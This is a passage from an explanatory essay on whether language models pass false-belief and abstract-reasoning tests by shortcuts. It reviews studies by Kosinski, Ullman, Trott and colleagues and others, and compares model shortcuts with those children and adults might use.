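| Name the original location if someone leaves, otherwise the present one | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

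The usual test contains only stories of the first kind, on which the first-mentioned rule scores 100%. Changing only the order of mention would expose that rule, but not the rule of naming the original location, which is right in both kinds of story where Maxi is away. Adding stories in which Maxi's belief is true exposes the second rule. Scores for each kind of story are also more informative than the total. The first three rules and random guessing all score 50% overall, but each of these rules always fails on two particular kinds of story, while guessing gets about half of each kind right. Researchers could require a subject to answer all four versions of a story correctly. A subject guessing between the two locations would pass one time in 16, and a subject following any of the first three rules would never pass.

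The last rule passes every test, although it does not depend on who leaves or what that person knows. Detecting it requires other changes, such as having Maxi's sister leave while Maxi watches. Counterbalancing only controls for cues that researchers think of. The first experiments with helpers and hinderers, for example, did not control for the bouncing.

### Answering from part of the problem

Some associations come from a story's content rather than its wording. For example, ordinary text about kitchens reflects the fact that chocolate is more likely to be in a cupboard than in an oven. Suppose Maxi puts his chocolate in the cupboard and his mother moves it to the oven while he is out. Asked where Maxi will look for it, a model might choose the cupboard without using the fact that he was absent. It would then do badly if the chocolate started in the oven and was moved to the cupboard.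 According to Mitchell, GPT-4 showed a related tendency, making more errors on tasks whose correct output was less common in training text than on equivalent tasks with more common outputs.

In the standard check, a partial-input baseline, the experimenter withholds the part of the problem that the test is about. For the Maxi story, the experimenter could ask where Maxi will look without saying where he put the chocolate or whether he saw his mother move it. If a model still does better than chance over many such stories, the remaining text must contain clues to some of the answers.

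A high score on the partial version doesn't show that the model ignores the rest when it has the whole story. A sensible person guessing where some chocolate was would also say the cupboard. Swapping the two locations in half the stories removes the advantage of guessing the more likely place. A score at chance doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some need the withheld part. The rule about someone leaving the room, for example, fails without the sentence in which Maxi leaves but works when that sentence is included.

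### When a correct answer comes with the wrong rule

Another way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it for the rule it used. Melanie Mitchell's group did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 480 items are split evenly among 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside.

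Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as an array of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, and had to give the new grid and the rule. The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

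Using Python and medium reasoning effort, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the items, compared with 73% for people. When the grid was correct, o3 gave the intended rule 72.7% of the time, Gemini 72.4% and Claude 80.3%. The figure for people was 91.1%, but this excludes the 18.8% of their correct answers for which the researchers could not classify the rule. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the human figure would be 74.0%, so the size of the gap depends on how many of them did.

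Some of the unintended rules relied on the number codes for the colours. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 decided which cells to change by finding the colour with the largest number, which worked on the examples only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. People could not have used the number codes, because they saw colours. Nobody has tested whether people would use the codes if they were given numbers. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude used another kind of shortcut, identifying the shape at the bottom of the pile by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of the space around it.

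In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?" in puzzles from two related benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 became substantially less accurate on both, even though the puzzles were otherwise the same. It may have been using the numbers as a cue or have become used to that format in training.

A stated rule is useful evidence if it fits what the model does. In the main comparison, the models' rules matched their own grids in 92% to 98% of the cases that the researchers could judge, including those where the grid was wrong. But a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid, because it could have found the grid in some other way and then described it. Also, when the researchers ran 48 of the items three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A stated rule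 is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. For example, if o3 picks the colour with the largest number, renumbering the colours should change its answer.

Testing a model on many new grids for each puzzle is another way to find rules that work only sometimes. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A partly correct rule would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in applying a correct one.

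### Which routes remain plausible

Exact recall can explain less of what models do than it once could. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of the grids in Mondorf and colleagues' new puzzles, which no model could do by reciting published answers. But recall is still a plausible explanation for a good score on a published test. Han and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to know the questionnaires better, so this problem may get worse as models improve. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% accuracy on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Memory may account for some of that difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, models had to draw the count over the original grid instead of as a separate bar.

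The evidence on whether models retrieve familiar solutions is more mixed. In the riddle experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven earlier models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but far fewer of the altered ones. Prompting the models to think in a structured way narrowed but did not close the gap.

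There is less reason to think that more capable models will stop using shortcuts based on cues and partial information. These shortcuts rely on regularities in the test, which a more capable model may be better at finding. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 more reasoning effort, without Python, its accuracy on the number grids rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with the intended rule fell from 72.3% to 68.4%.

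## What models do when false-belief stories are altered

A model that passes false-belief stories by using a shortcut should fail when someone changes the feature the shortcut depends on. Researchers have been running this kind of test since 2022, at first on GPT-3 and its successors and more recently on dozens of open-weight models.

### Forty tasks with controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven models two kinds of story. In one, an object is moved, as in the Maxi story. In the other, a character finds a container with the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside and reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

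Each of Kosinski's 40 newly written tasks consisted of eight stories. In one, the character has a false belief. In three similarly worded controls, the character has a true belief. The other four stories are reversed versions of these, with popcorn and chocolate swapped, for instance. The model completed two sentences about each story, and Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all 16 answers were correct. Guessing between two options for each answer would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts. Always naming what is on the label would also fail, because that answer is wrong in the controls.

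The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Two models from the months before it, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, each solved 20%, and smaller and older models solved none. The strict scoring understates how well the weaker models answered individual questions. If mistakes fell at random, a model that got about 90% of the answers right would solve 20% of the tasks, and one that got about 98% right would solve 75%. Kosinski notes that 75% matches the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but the comparison is rough because those children took different tests.

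Requiring models to pass the controls seems to have lowered their scores substantially. In an early version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski reported that davinci-002 solved 70% of the false-belief tasks. In the final version, which also required models to pass every control, the newer davinci-003 solved only 20%.

### Transparent bags and trusted friends

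Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the popcorn story and one moved-object story from the early version of Kosinski's paper, each in four ways. In the moved-object story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and also leaves, and John comes back. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which had done best in the early version of Kosinski's paper.

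Ullman gave the model unfinished sentences and recorded the probability of each of two possible endings. One sentence was about a belief, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the other was about what the character likes or will do, such as one saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating what she thinks is in it. With the original stories, GPT-3.5 gave the correct belief a probability of 98% or 99%. The table shows the probability it gave the same answer after each change, when that answer was no longer justified.

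| Change to the story | Why the answer should change | Belief sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% | 78% |
| A friend tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | She knows that the label is wrong | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in it | 87% | 63% |
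| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he returns | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks round | John can see the cat | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | John knows about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the unjustified answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The question about Mark is especially informative because it adds no physical facts to the story. A model that had only learned that people in such stories look where the object used to be would give that answer for both Mark and John.

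Some of the other alterations are less clear-cut. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn either, so neither of the two endings is right. In the three stories where John should know the truth, Ullman kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that he is still mistaken.

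Ullman also corrected one result. An earlier version of the paper reported that making the bag transparent led GPT-3.5 to the wrong answer on both sentences. The second error, as far as Ullman could tell, came from an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, "chocolate" led "popcorn" by 53% to 39%, but with a single space, "popcorn" led by 58% to 36%. So a change in a model's answer may have nothing to do with the change in the story that the experimenter is testing.

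We can't estimate from eight hand-picked examples how often GPT-3.5 would fail. Ullman argues that failures should nevertheless count for more than the average score. A machine that answers 100 small multiplication questions but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, and it would be misleading to call it over 99% successful at multiplication. The comparison is fair only if the altered question requires the same skill and little else. Multiplying large numbers takes more steps, and someone who understands multiplication may get one wrong. Likewise, a model might fail to work out what Sam can see and still be able to reason about what she believes.

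### Why GPT-4 failed with the transparent container

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which the reasoning fails. They started from an experiment by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who had applied Ullman's alterations to many of Kosinski's stories. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right 18.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

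Perhaps the models were missing some inference that people make without noticing. To reach the right answer, a reader has to work out that Anna can see into a transparent container, that she looks at it when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees. Pi and colleagues wrote one such inference into the story at a time and measured how much it helped, a method they call SCALPEL. They used 14 stories and sampled 20 answers to each version. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

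| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what it says | 27% |
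| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and visualises what is inside | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, but stating that Anna recognised the contents helped greatly. The last two rows test other explanations of that improvement. The added sentence might have made the model less likely to repeat the label by separating it from the question. But a sentence about recognising what is written on the container adds the same distance and helped much less. The added sentence might also have helped by mentioning Anna's mind, but the sentence with "visualises" does that too and helped less. This last control is imperfect, since Anna might visualise the contents that the label led her to expect.

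Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually failed because it did not infer that Anna would recognise what she was looking at. Their altered stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than Shapira's were, so resemblance to familiar stories is unlikely to explain the improvement. The improvement also appeared in 13 of the 14 stories. GPT-3.5 improved too, but only to 54%, so it probably lacked something else as well.

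What this shows about theory of mind depends on what we count as belief reasoning. If it only means working out what someone will do given what they know, GPT-4 may have been capable of it and failed at an earlier step. But understanding that people know about things they have seen is arguably part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues point out. The wording that GPT-4 succeeded on also removes much of the test, because it states that Anna recognises the contents, so the model no longer has to infer what she knows from what she can see.

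### The same alterations given to people

Ullman assumed that the alterations would make no difference to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models again did badly. If people who can reason about beliefs also fail on a story, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model can't reason about beliefs.

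GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, each tested in 15 separate chats, scored at or near the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, as did the human participants. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new stories with the same logic as the published ones but different content. Scores on these were nearly perfect too. Only 5 of 51 people made a mistake, typically by giving an incomplete answer such as "He'll look in the room". So the models had not simply memorised the published stories, though they may have learned the plot the stories share.

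### How the choice of items affects the score

Strachan and colleagues also used a test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that the curtains in Jill's home are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B scored better than people, with perfect accuracy in all but one run. GPT-4 scored worse than people, mostly because it answered that the story didn't give enough information.

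Follow-up tests reversed this ranking. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 made no mistakes. They also varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that LLaMA2-70B wasn't actually better. It may have tended to say that people didn't know, which is always the correct answer on the original test. False-belief stories without true-belief controls have the same weakness.

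Selecting stories for difficulty can instead make a score misleadingly low. *ExploreToM* (2025), by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, used a program to assemble stories from simple events, such as people entering a room, moving objects and telling each other things. The program tracked who knew what to work out the right answers, and it searched for stories that models would find hard. GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting stories was as low as 9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's was as low as 0%.

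Because the stories were selected for making models fail, these figures do not mean that the models would get 91% or 100% of ordinary stories wrong. Suppose a model answers correctly on 95 of every 100 stories the program can build. A search that keeps only the other five will give an accuracy of 0%, and a less thorough search will give something between 0% and 95%. The low scores are good evidence that a model has weaknesses, and studying the failed stories can help identify them. But estimating how often a model fails, or comparing it fairly with people, requires a sample of stories chosen without regard to the model's answers.

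### A balanced set of stories

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues built the kind of balanced test that can expose simple rules about wording. They wrote 12 new moved-object scenarios and made 16 versions of each, which gives 192 passages. The versions combine four features, each with two settings:

- whether the main character is away during the move or watches it;
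- whether the passage mentions the original or the new location first;
- which of the two locations it mentions last;
- whether the final sentence is about a thought ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the").

The passages also mention each location equally often. In the versions where Sean watches Anna move the book, he still leaves the room afterwards and comes back. A model that named the original location whenever someone leaves would therefore score only 50%, no better than with the simpler rules.

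Trott and colleagues tested the davinci-002 version of GPT-3, which counts as an old model now, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave to the two locations:

log-odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

The log-odds are positive when the model gives the original location a higher probability than the new one, and negative when it gives it a lower probability. A model can therefore be sensitive to what Sean saw without being accurate. Suppose its log-odds are 3 when Sean was away and 1 when he was watching. They are lower when he was watching, as they should be, so the model is sensitive to what he saw. But they are positive in both stories, so it gets the second one wrong.

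GPT-3 was sensitive in this way and chose the correct location 74.5% of the time. It also gave the original location a higher probability when that location was mentioned first. When the researchers let the model produce any next word instead of comparing two, its accuracy was similar, at 73.4%.

For the human comparison, 1,156 people on an online platform each read one passage and supplied the last word. The researchers then asked them where the object had been at the start and the end. They excluded anyone who got either location wrong, along with some others. The remaining 613 people were 82.7% accurate. GPT-3 appears to do worse than people partly because of this filter. Among everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two locations, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

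Trott and colleagues think 82.7% is the more accurate figure, and they chose the exclusions before collecting the data. Three quarters of the incorrect answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests people weren't paying attention. But the checks also exclude people who followed the story and lost track of the object. GPT-3 answered both checks correctly on only 86% of the items, and the researchers did not exclude its answers to the rest.

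They also found that GPT-3's probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. After the analysis allowed for GPT-3's preference on each passage, people's answers still depended on whether the character had seen the move. At least in this model, the patterns learned from text were not enough to reproduce people's sensitivity to what the character knew.

### Forty-one open-weight models

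In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 41 open-weight models from five families, using the same passages and human data. Only 14 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character saw the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models reached 74.5%, matching GPT-3 but below the 82.7% for people.

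Larger models generally did better, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A supplementary test of seven bigger models found that all were sensitive, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%. Posing the task as a question instead of an unfinished sentence raised the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%, but it didn't help the best ones.

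The wording of the story's final sentence had a surprisingly large effect. Models were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks" than after a phrase about looking for the object. The ordinary use of "thinks" may explain this. If I know that Bo went to the store and Alex believes it, I will normally say that Alex "knows" it. Saying that Alex "thinks" so suggests that I am unsure or that Alex is wrong. A model could learn from many such sentences to associate "thinks" with false beliefs.

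People showed the same bias, about as strongly as the average model. But whether the character had seen the move affected people much more than it affected any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that the association with a single word may be easier to learn from text than the more complicated task of tracking what each character knows.

### How "thinks" can inflate a false-belief score

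In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models. Some were base models, which have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, while others had been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Across the models, the word "thinks" improved accuracy when the character's belief was false and reduced it when the belief was true. Larger models did better with false beliefs but tended to do worse with true ones.

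The researchers looked more closely at OLMo 2, a family of models with openly available training data. They did not find the test passages in that data, so the models had not memorised them. The table, based on the reported accuracies, shows how often the models chose the original location at the end of pre-training, before any fine-tuning. A perfect score would be 100% in both "away" columns and 0% in both "watching" columns.

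| Model size (parameters) | "Thinks", away | "Thinks", watching | "Goes to get", away | "Goes to get", watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% on false-belief stories ending with "thinks", mostly because it generally preferred the original location. It also chose that location in 81% of the true-belief stories, where the character had watched the move. A test with only false-belief stories would not have revealed this preference. After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model had the opposite preference. It nearly always chose the new location, so it scored 100% on true-belief stories and 4% on false-belief ones.

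The largest model's answers depend on both what the character saw and the wording of the last sentence. It chose the original location more often when the character was away, by 33 percentage points when the last sentence used "thinks" and 58 when it used "goes to get". We would miss the effect of the wording if we looked only at false-belief stories, and a wrong answer does not by itself show that the model ignored the story's events.

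Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the internal activity of an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model. They calculated the average difference between the model's activity for sentences with "thinks" and for sentences with "goes to get", then added that difference to its activity as it processed new stories. The model then did better on false-belief stories ending in "goes to get" and worse on the corresponding true-belief stories, much as if the word had been "thinks". This supports the idea that information associated with "thinks" affects the model's answer.

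Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Instruction tuning made the false-belief stories with "goes to get" somewhat easier, but the final sentence affected models trained to reason even more than it affected base models. However, the experimenters compared the probabilities of the two locations immediately after the story, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first. The result does not show how they would have done if they had.

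Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that we can fairly attribute theory of mind to a model only if it does equally well with true and false beliefs. That standard may be too strict, since the adults in Trott and colleagues' original experiment also found the true-belief stories somewhat harder. But the gap was much larger in the models, which is a good reason not to rely on the false-belief score alone.

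### What is known about stronger models

Most of these failures come from GPT-4, its predecessors, or open-weight models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they do not establish that current frontier models would fail the transparent-bag story. Trott and colleagues left closed models out of their 2026 study because developers disclose too little about how they trained them to answer the study's questions, but they think it plausible that such models would do better. The experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, in which newer models often responded as if the altered riddles still contained a trick, gives some reason for caution, although it did not test reasoning about beliefs.

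Interactive games provide evidence about newer models without using a familiar story. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 251 people in two games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The other is rock-paper-scissors, with arbitrary letters replacing the usual names because models have biases about those words. The opponent was always a computer program, and in rock-paper-scissors its strategy varied in how far it took the player's reasoning into account.

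GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the employee game. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to each opponent and did better than people. GPT-4.1 earned less than people in the employee game, but about as much when the researchers had it predict the opponent's choice before making its own.

A model can't win these games by recalling a familiar false-belief story such as Maxi's, but it might win by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves without attributing beliefs to the opponent. Models were also given the history of previous choices in the prompt, whereas people playing rock-paper-scissors had to remember it and choose within three seconds. GPT-5's better score may partly reflect that advantage.

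### Which explanations of success remain

Verbatim recall is a poor explanation for most of these successes. Kosinski, Trott et al. and Strachan et al. all used newly written stories, and the search of OLMo 2's training data ruled out copies of the test passages for that model family. Later models, however, may have seen the stories in training.

The simplest rules about wording also fail. Always picking the original location, the new location or the one mentioned first could not solve any of Kosinski's tasks or score above 50% on Trott and colleagues' passages. Such preferences can still influence a model's answers, as they did with OLMo 2, but the largest OLMo 2 model must also have used some information about the events.

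A model may answer correctly without using the character's belief. It could get all 192 of Trott and colleagues' passages right by choosing the original location when the move happens after the character leaves, and the new location otherwise. This rule is more specific than the one about someone leaving the room, but it still doesn't involve what the character believes. It would give the wrong answer when Mark phones John about the cat, or when the question is about Mark, and GPT-3.5 made both mistakes. GPT-4's success on Kosinski's controls makes such a rule less likely but doesn't exclude every learned association. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for further tests of that possibility.

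Even a model that handled all of these alterations might be using a general ability to keep an outdated description separate from the current facts. People need a similar ability to answer questions about an old photograph of a room that has since been rearranged, and Sahin and colleagues found that some of the same internal components are active when models work on false-belief stories and on photograph questions. More stories about moved objects are unlikely to settle whether a model also represents beliefs as such, because a model should answer correctly either way.

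## Whether people also pass these tests by shortcuts

If a language model can pass false-belief tasks without reasoning about beliefs, perhaps some people do too. Kosinski raised this worry in the early version of his paper, where he suggested that the models might have solved his stories by using regularities in language that even the psychologists who designed the tasks had not noticed. If so, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" Psychologists would then have to re-examine the tasks and decades of research based on them.

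As his critics restate this, either the models that pass have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people. But in the final version of the paper, Kosinski accepts that models probably got some answers right by recalling similar stories or following patterns in the language. He suggests that they may have got others right by tracking what the characters believed.

### Why the dilemma does not follow

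The dilemma assumes that a child could be passing a test in the same way as a model, whatever that way is. This assumption matters for the robot that Hu and colleagues imagine, which passes the mirror test by following a rule about red dots. A child has had no occasion to learn such a rule, so the robot's success gives us no new reason to doubt that children who pass recognise themselves.

The robot example makes the dilemma look easier to avoid than it is, because the engineer wrote the robot's rule for a single test. A language model learns its rules from text that people wrote. Children hear people talk every day, so they might learn some of the same rules.

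Ullman argues that we can still treat a child's pass and a model's pass differently, because we know more about children and models than their answers. Children receive far less language than models do, and we have reason to think that the two are built differently. He compares this to being told to have a nice day, which we can ignore if the words come from a motion detector wired to a recording, but which it would be rude to ignore from a person.

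Trott and colleagues call this position differential construct validity, meaning that a test can be valid for one population and not for another. They contrast it with a "duck test" view, on which anything that behaves as if it attributes beliefs should be credited with attributing them. They also describe a view on which language models cannot reason about beliefs because they lack a body or a social life, so a model's success must be evidence that the task is flawed. That conclusion is too strong if it means the task is flawed for everyone. If models lack the capacity, their success shows only that the task does not measure it in models.

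### When a model's success does bear on the human test

A model's success is relevant to the human test when people could plausibly pass in the same way. Studying how a model passes can show that a shortcut works, but not how many children use it. The rate at which children pass without having the tested capacity depends on both.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that children who understand false beliefs pass 90% of the time and children who don't pass 10% of the time, so that a pass raises the probability of understanding from 0.50 to 0.90. If a model passes by reciting a published article, and one in 1,000 of the children who lack the understanding could do the same, the probability that a child who passes understands false beliefs stays at about 0.90. If the model instead uses a simple rule that always works, and 30% of the children who lack the understanding also use it, those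 children's pass rate rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, and the probability falls to about 0.71.

Whether children could learn a model's rule depends partly on how much language they would need to hear. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times the higher ten-year estimate. A child could not learn a rule that requires that much text. Trott and colleagues caution that the amount needed may depend on the size of the network, and a human brain has hundreds of times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters, though the two are hard to compare.

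At least one cue influences both people and models. In the study of 41 open-weight models, the word "thinks" pushed both towards the original location. But what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected the models, so although the cue can distort human scores, it cannot be the main reason people pass.

### What Bloom and German objected to

Psychologists had doubts about false-belief tasks long before language models could pass them. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, objected that the task demands too many abilities besides theory of mind. A child has to follow a story about two characters, remember where the object was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

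Three-year-olds also tend to fail similar puzzles that involve no beliefs. In one, the experimenter photographs a scene, changes it, and asks the child what the photograph shows. In another, a marble is in a box behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket, then asks where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds may answer wrongly because they find it hard to set aside what is in front of them.

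Bloom and German's other objection is that theory of mind covers much more than false beliefs. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf, and the children later asked a parent for help getting it. They were more likely to name the toy and point to it if the parent had been away when it went on the shelf. They seemed to take account of what the parent knew, even though children that age fail false-belief tasks.

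Both objections are mainly about children who fail. Bloom and German thought that success was informative, and that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. Their paper therefore gives little support to the claim that people pass without understanding beliefs, because that claim needs evidence about children who pass.

### A rule about seeing and knowing

Fabricius, Gonzales, Pesch and colleagues (2021) claim in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* to have evidence that young children pass false-belief tasks without understanding false beliefs. On their account, the children rely on a simpler idea, that people who can see what is going on know about it and people who can't see it don't. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* gives the rest of the reasoning, which is that people who know will act correctly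 and people who don't know will act incorrectly.

In the Maxi story, Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate, so a child using these rules expects him to look in the wrong place. The chocolate is in the drawer and the only other place is the cupboard, so the child answers that Maxi will look in the cupboard. This is correct, but the child has not worked out what Maxi believes.

Fabricius and colleagues also think that children at this stage do not understand that people still remember what they knew after the situation changes. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate from the cupboard to the drawer, goes out and comes back. He should look in the drawer. A child who thinks Maxi stopped knowing when he stopped seeing will expect him to get it wrong and will say the cupboard. Adding a third hiding place provides another check, because a child who expects Maxi to be wrong then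 has two wrong places to choose from. The table shows what each way of reasoning predicts.

| What the child assumes | Maxi away, two places | Maxi watches, leaves and returns | Maxi away, three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look where things are | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| People who can't see go wrong | Right | Wrong | Right half the time |
| People act on what they believe | Right | Right | Right |

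If children move through these stages in order, they should do well on true-belief stories at three, badly at four and five, and well again when they are older. *True or False* (Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues, 2010) reported three studies with 188 children, and the first found this pattern in two different true-belief tasks. The results with three places also fit these stages. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, young children divided their answers evenly between the two empty boxes, though Maxi had reason to look in only one.

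The accepted view is that four-year-olds understand false beliefs and fail the true-belief stories for some other reason. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, attributes these failures to the way the questions are asked. Everyone has just seen that Maxi knows where the chocolate is, so it is odd for an adult to ask where he will look, and the child may suspect a trick. The reply also points out that children of this age pass many related tasks. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) investigated such conversational causes in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*.

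Results from adults give this reply some support. The adults in Trott and colleagues' experiment did slightly worse on true-belief passages, in which the character watched the move, left and came back. Adults understand that people remember what they have seen, so true-belief stories can cause mistakes in people who have the capacity. But a strange question does not obviously explain the results with three places, where the question is the usual one about a character with a false belief. *Perceptual access reasoning*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, treats those results as a difficulty for the leading accounts of how theory of mind develops.

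Even if Fabricius is right, the children are reasoning about more than where the chocolate is. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes the rule as one that attributes no mental states, but a child who uses it must have some notion of knowing and not knowing. If theory of mind includes reasoning about what others know, these children have part of it. But they would not understand that Maxi has a particular belief, which leads him to a particular place.

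This dispute affects how we should judge models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues proposed crediting a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well with true and false beliefs. Many four- and five-year-olds would fail that test. If we excuse the children because the question is odd, we should check whether something similar explains the model's mistakes. And if we take the model's mistakes as proof that it has no theory of mind, we should be ready to accept Fabricius's conclusion about the children.

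### Other tests of theory of mind

False-belief tasks at least involve a character whose view of the world differs from the child's, which many other tests do not ensure. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti examined whether the classic tests require people to represent someone else's mental state. They concluded that most do not, and that some can be passed without representing any mental state at all.

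People may get some answers right on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test by elimination. The test shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words fits each one best. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop* describes an item whose photograph people generally rate as positive, although all four options ("aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified") are negative. Many people still choose the official answer, "distrustful", quite possibly because the other three words fit even worse. Elimination only works because the test supplies the options, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how well someone reads faces outside the test.

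### How content affects human reasoning

People also use shortcuts on reasoning tests that don't involve other minds. In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back.

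People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same, but now they can use what they know about bars. A psychologist who gave only this version would overestimate how well people can apply a conditional rule to unfamiliar material.

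People who know a rule do not always apply it consistently. In experiments by Gary Lupyan, people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many who classified it correctly still said it was less even than 400.

### The same errors in people and models

Zach Studdiford and Lupyan later compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 everyday problems in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). Each problem was a short description with a missing word or phrase and two possible answers. For example, Ali bumps a glass off a table, and the reader has to say whether it breaks. Some problems asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause.

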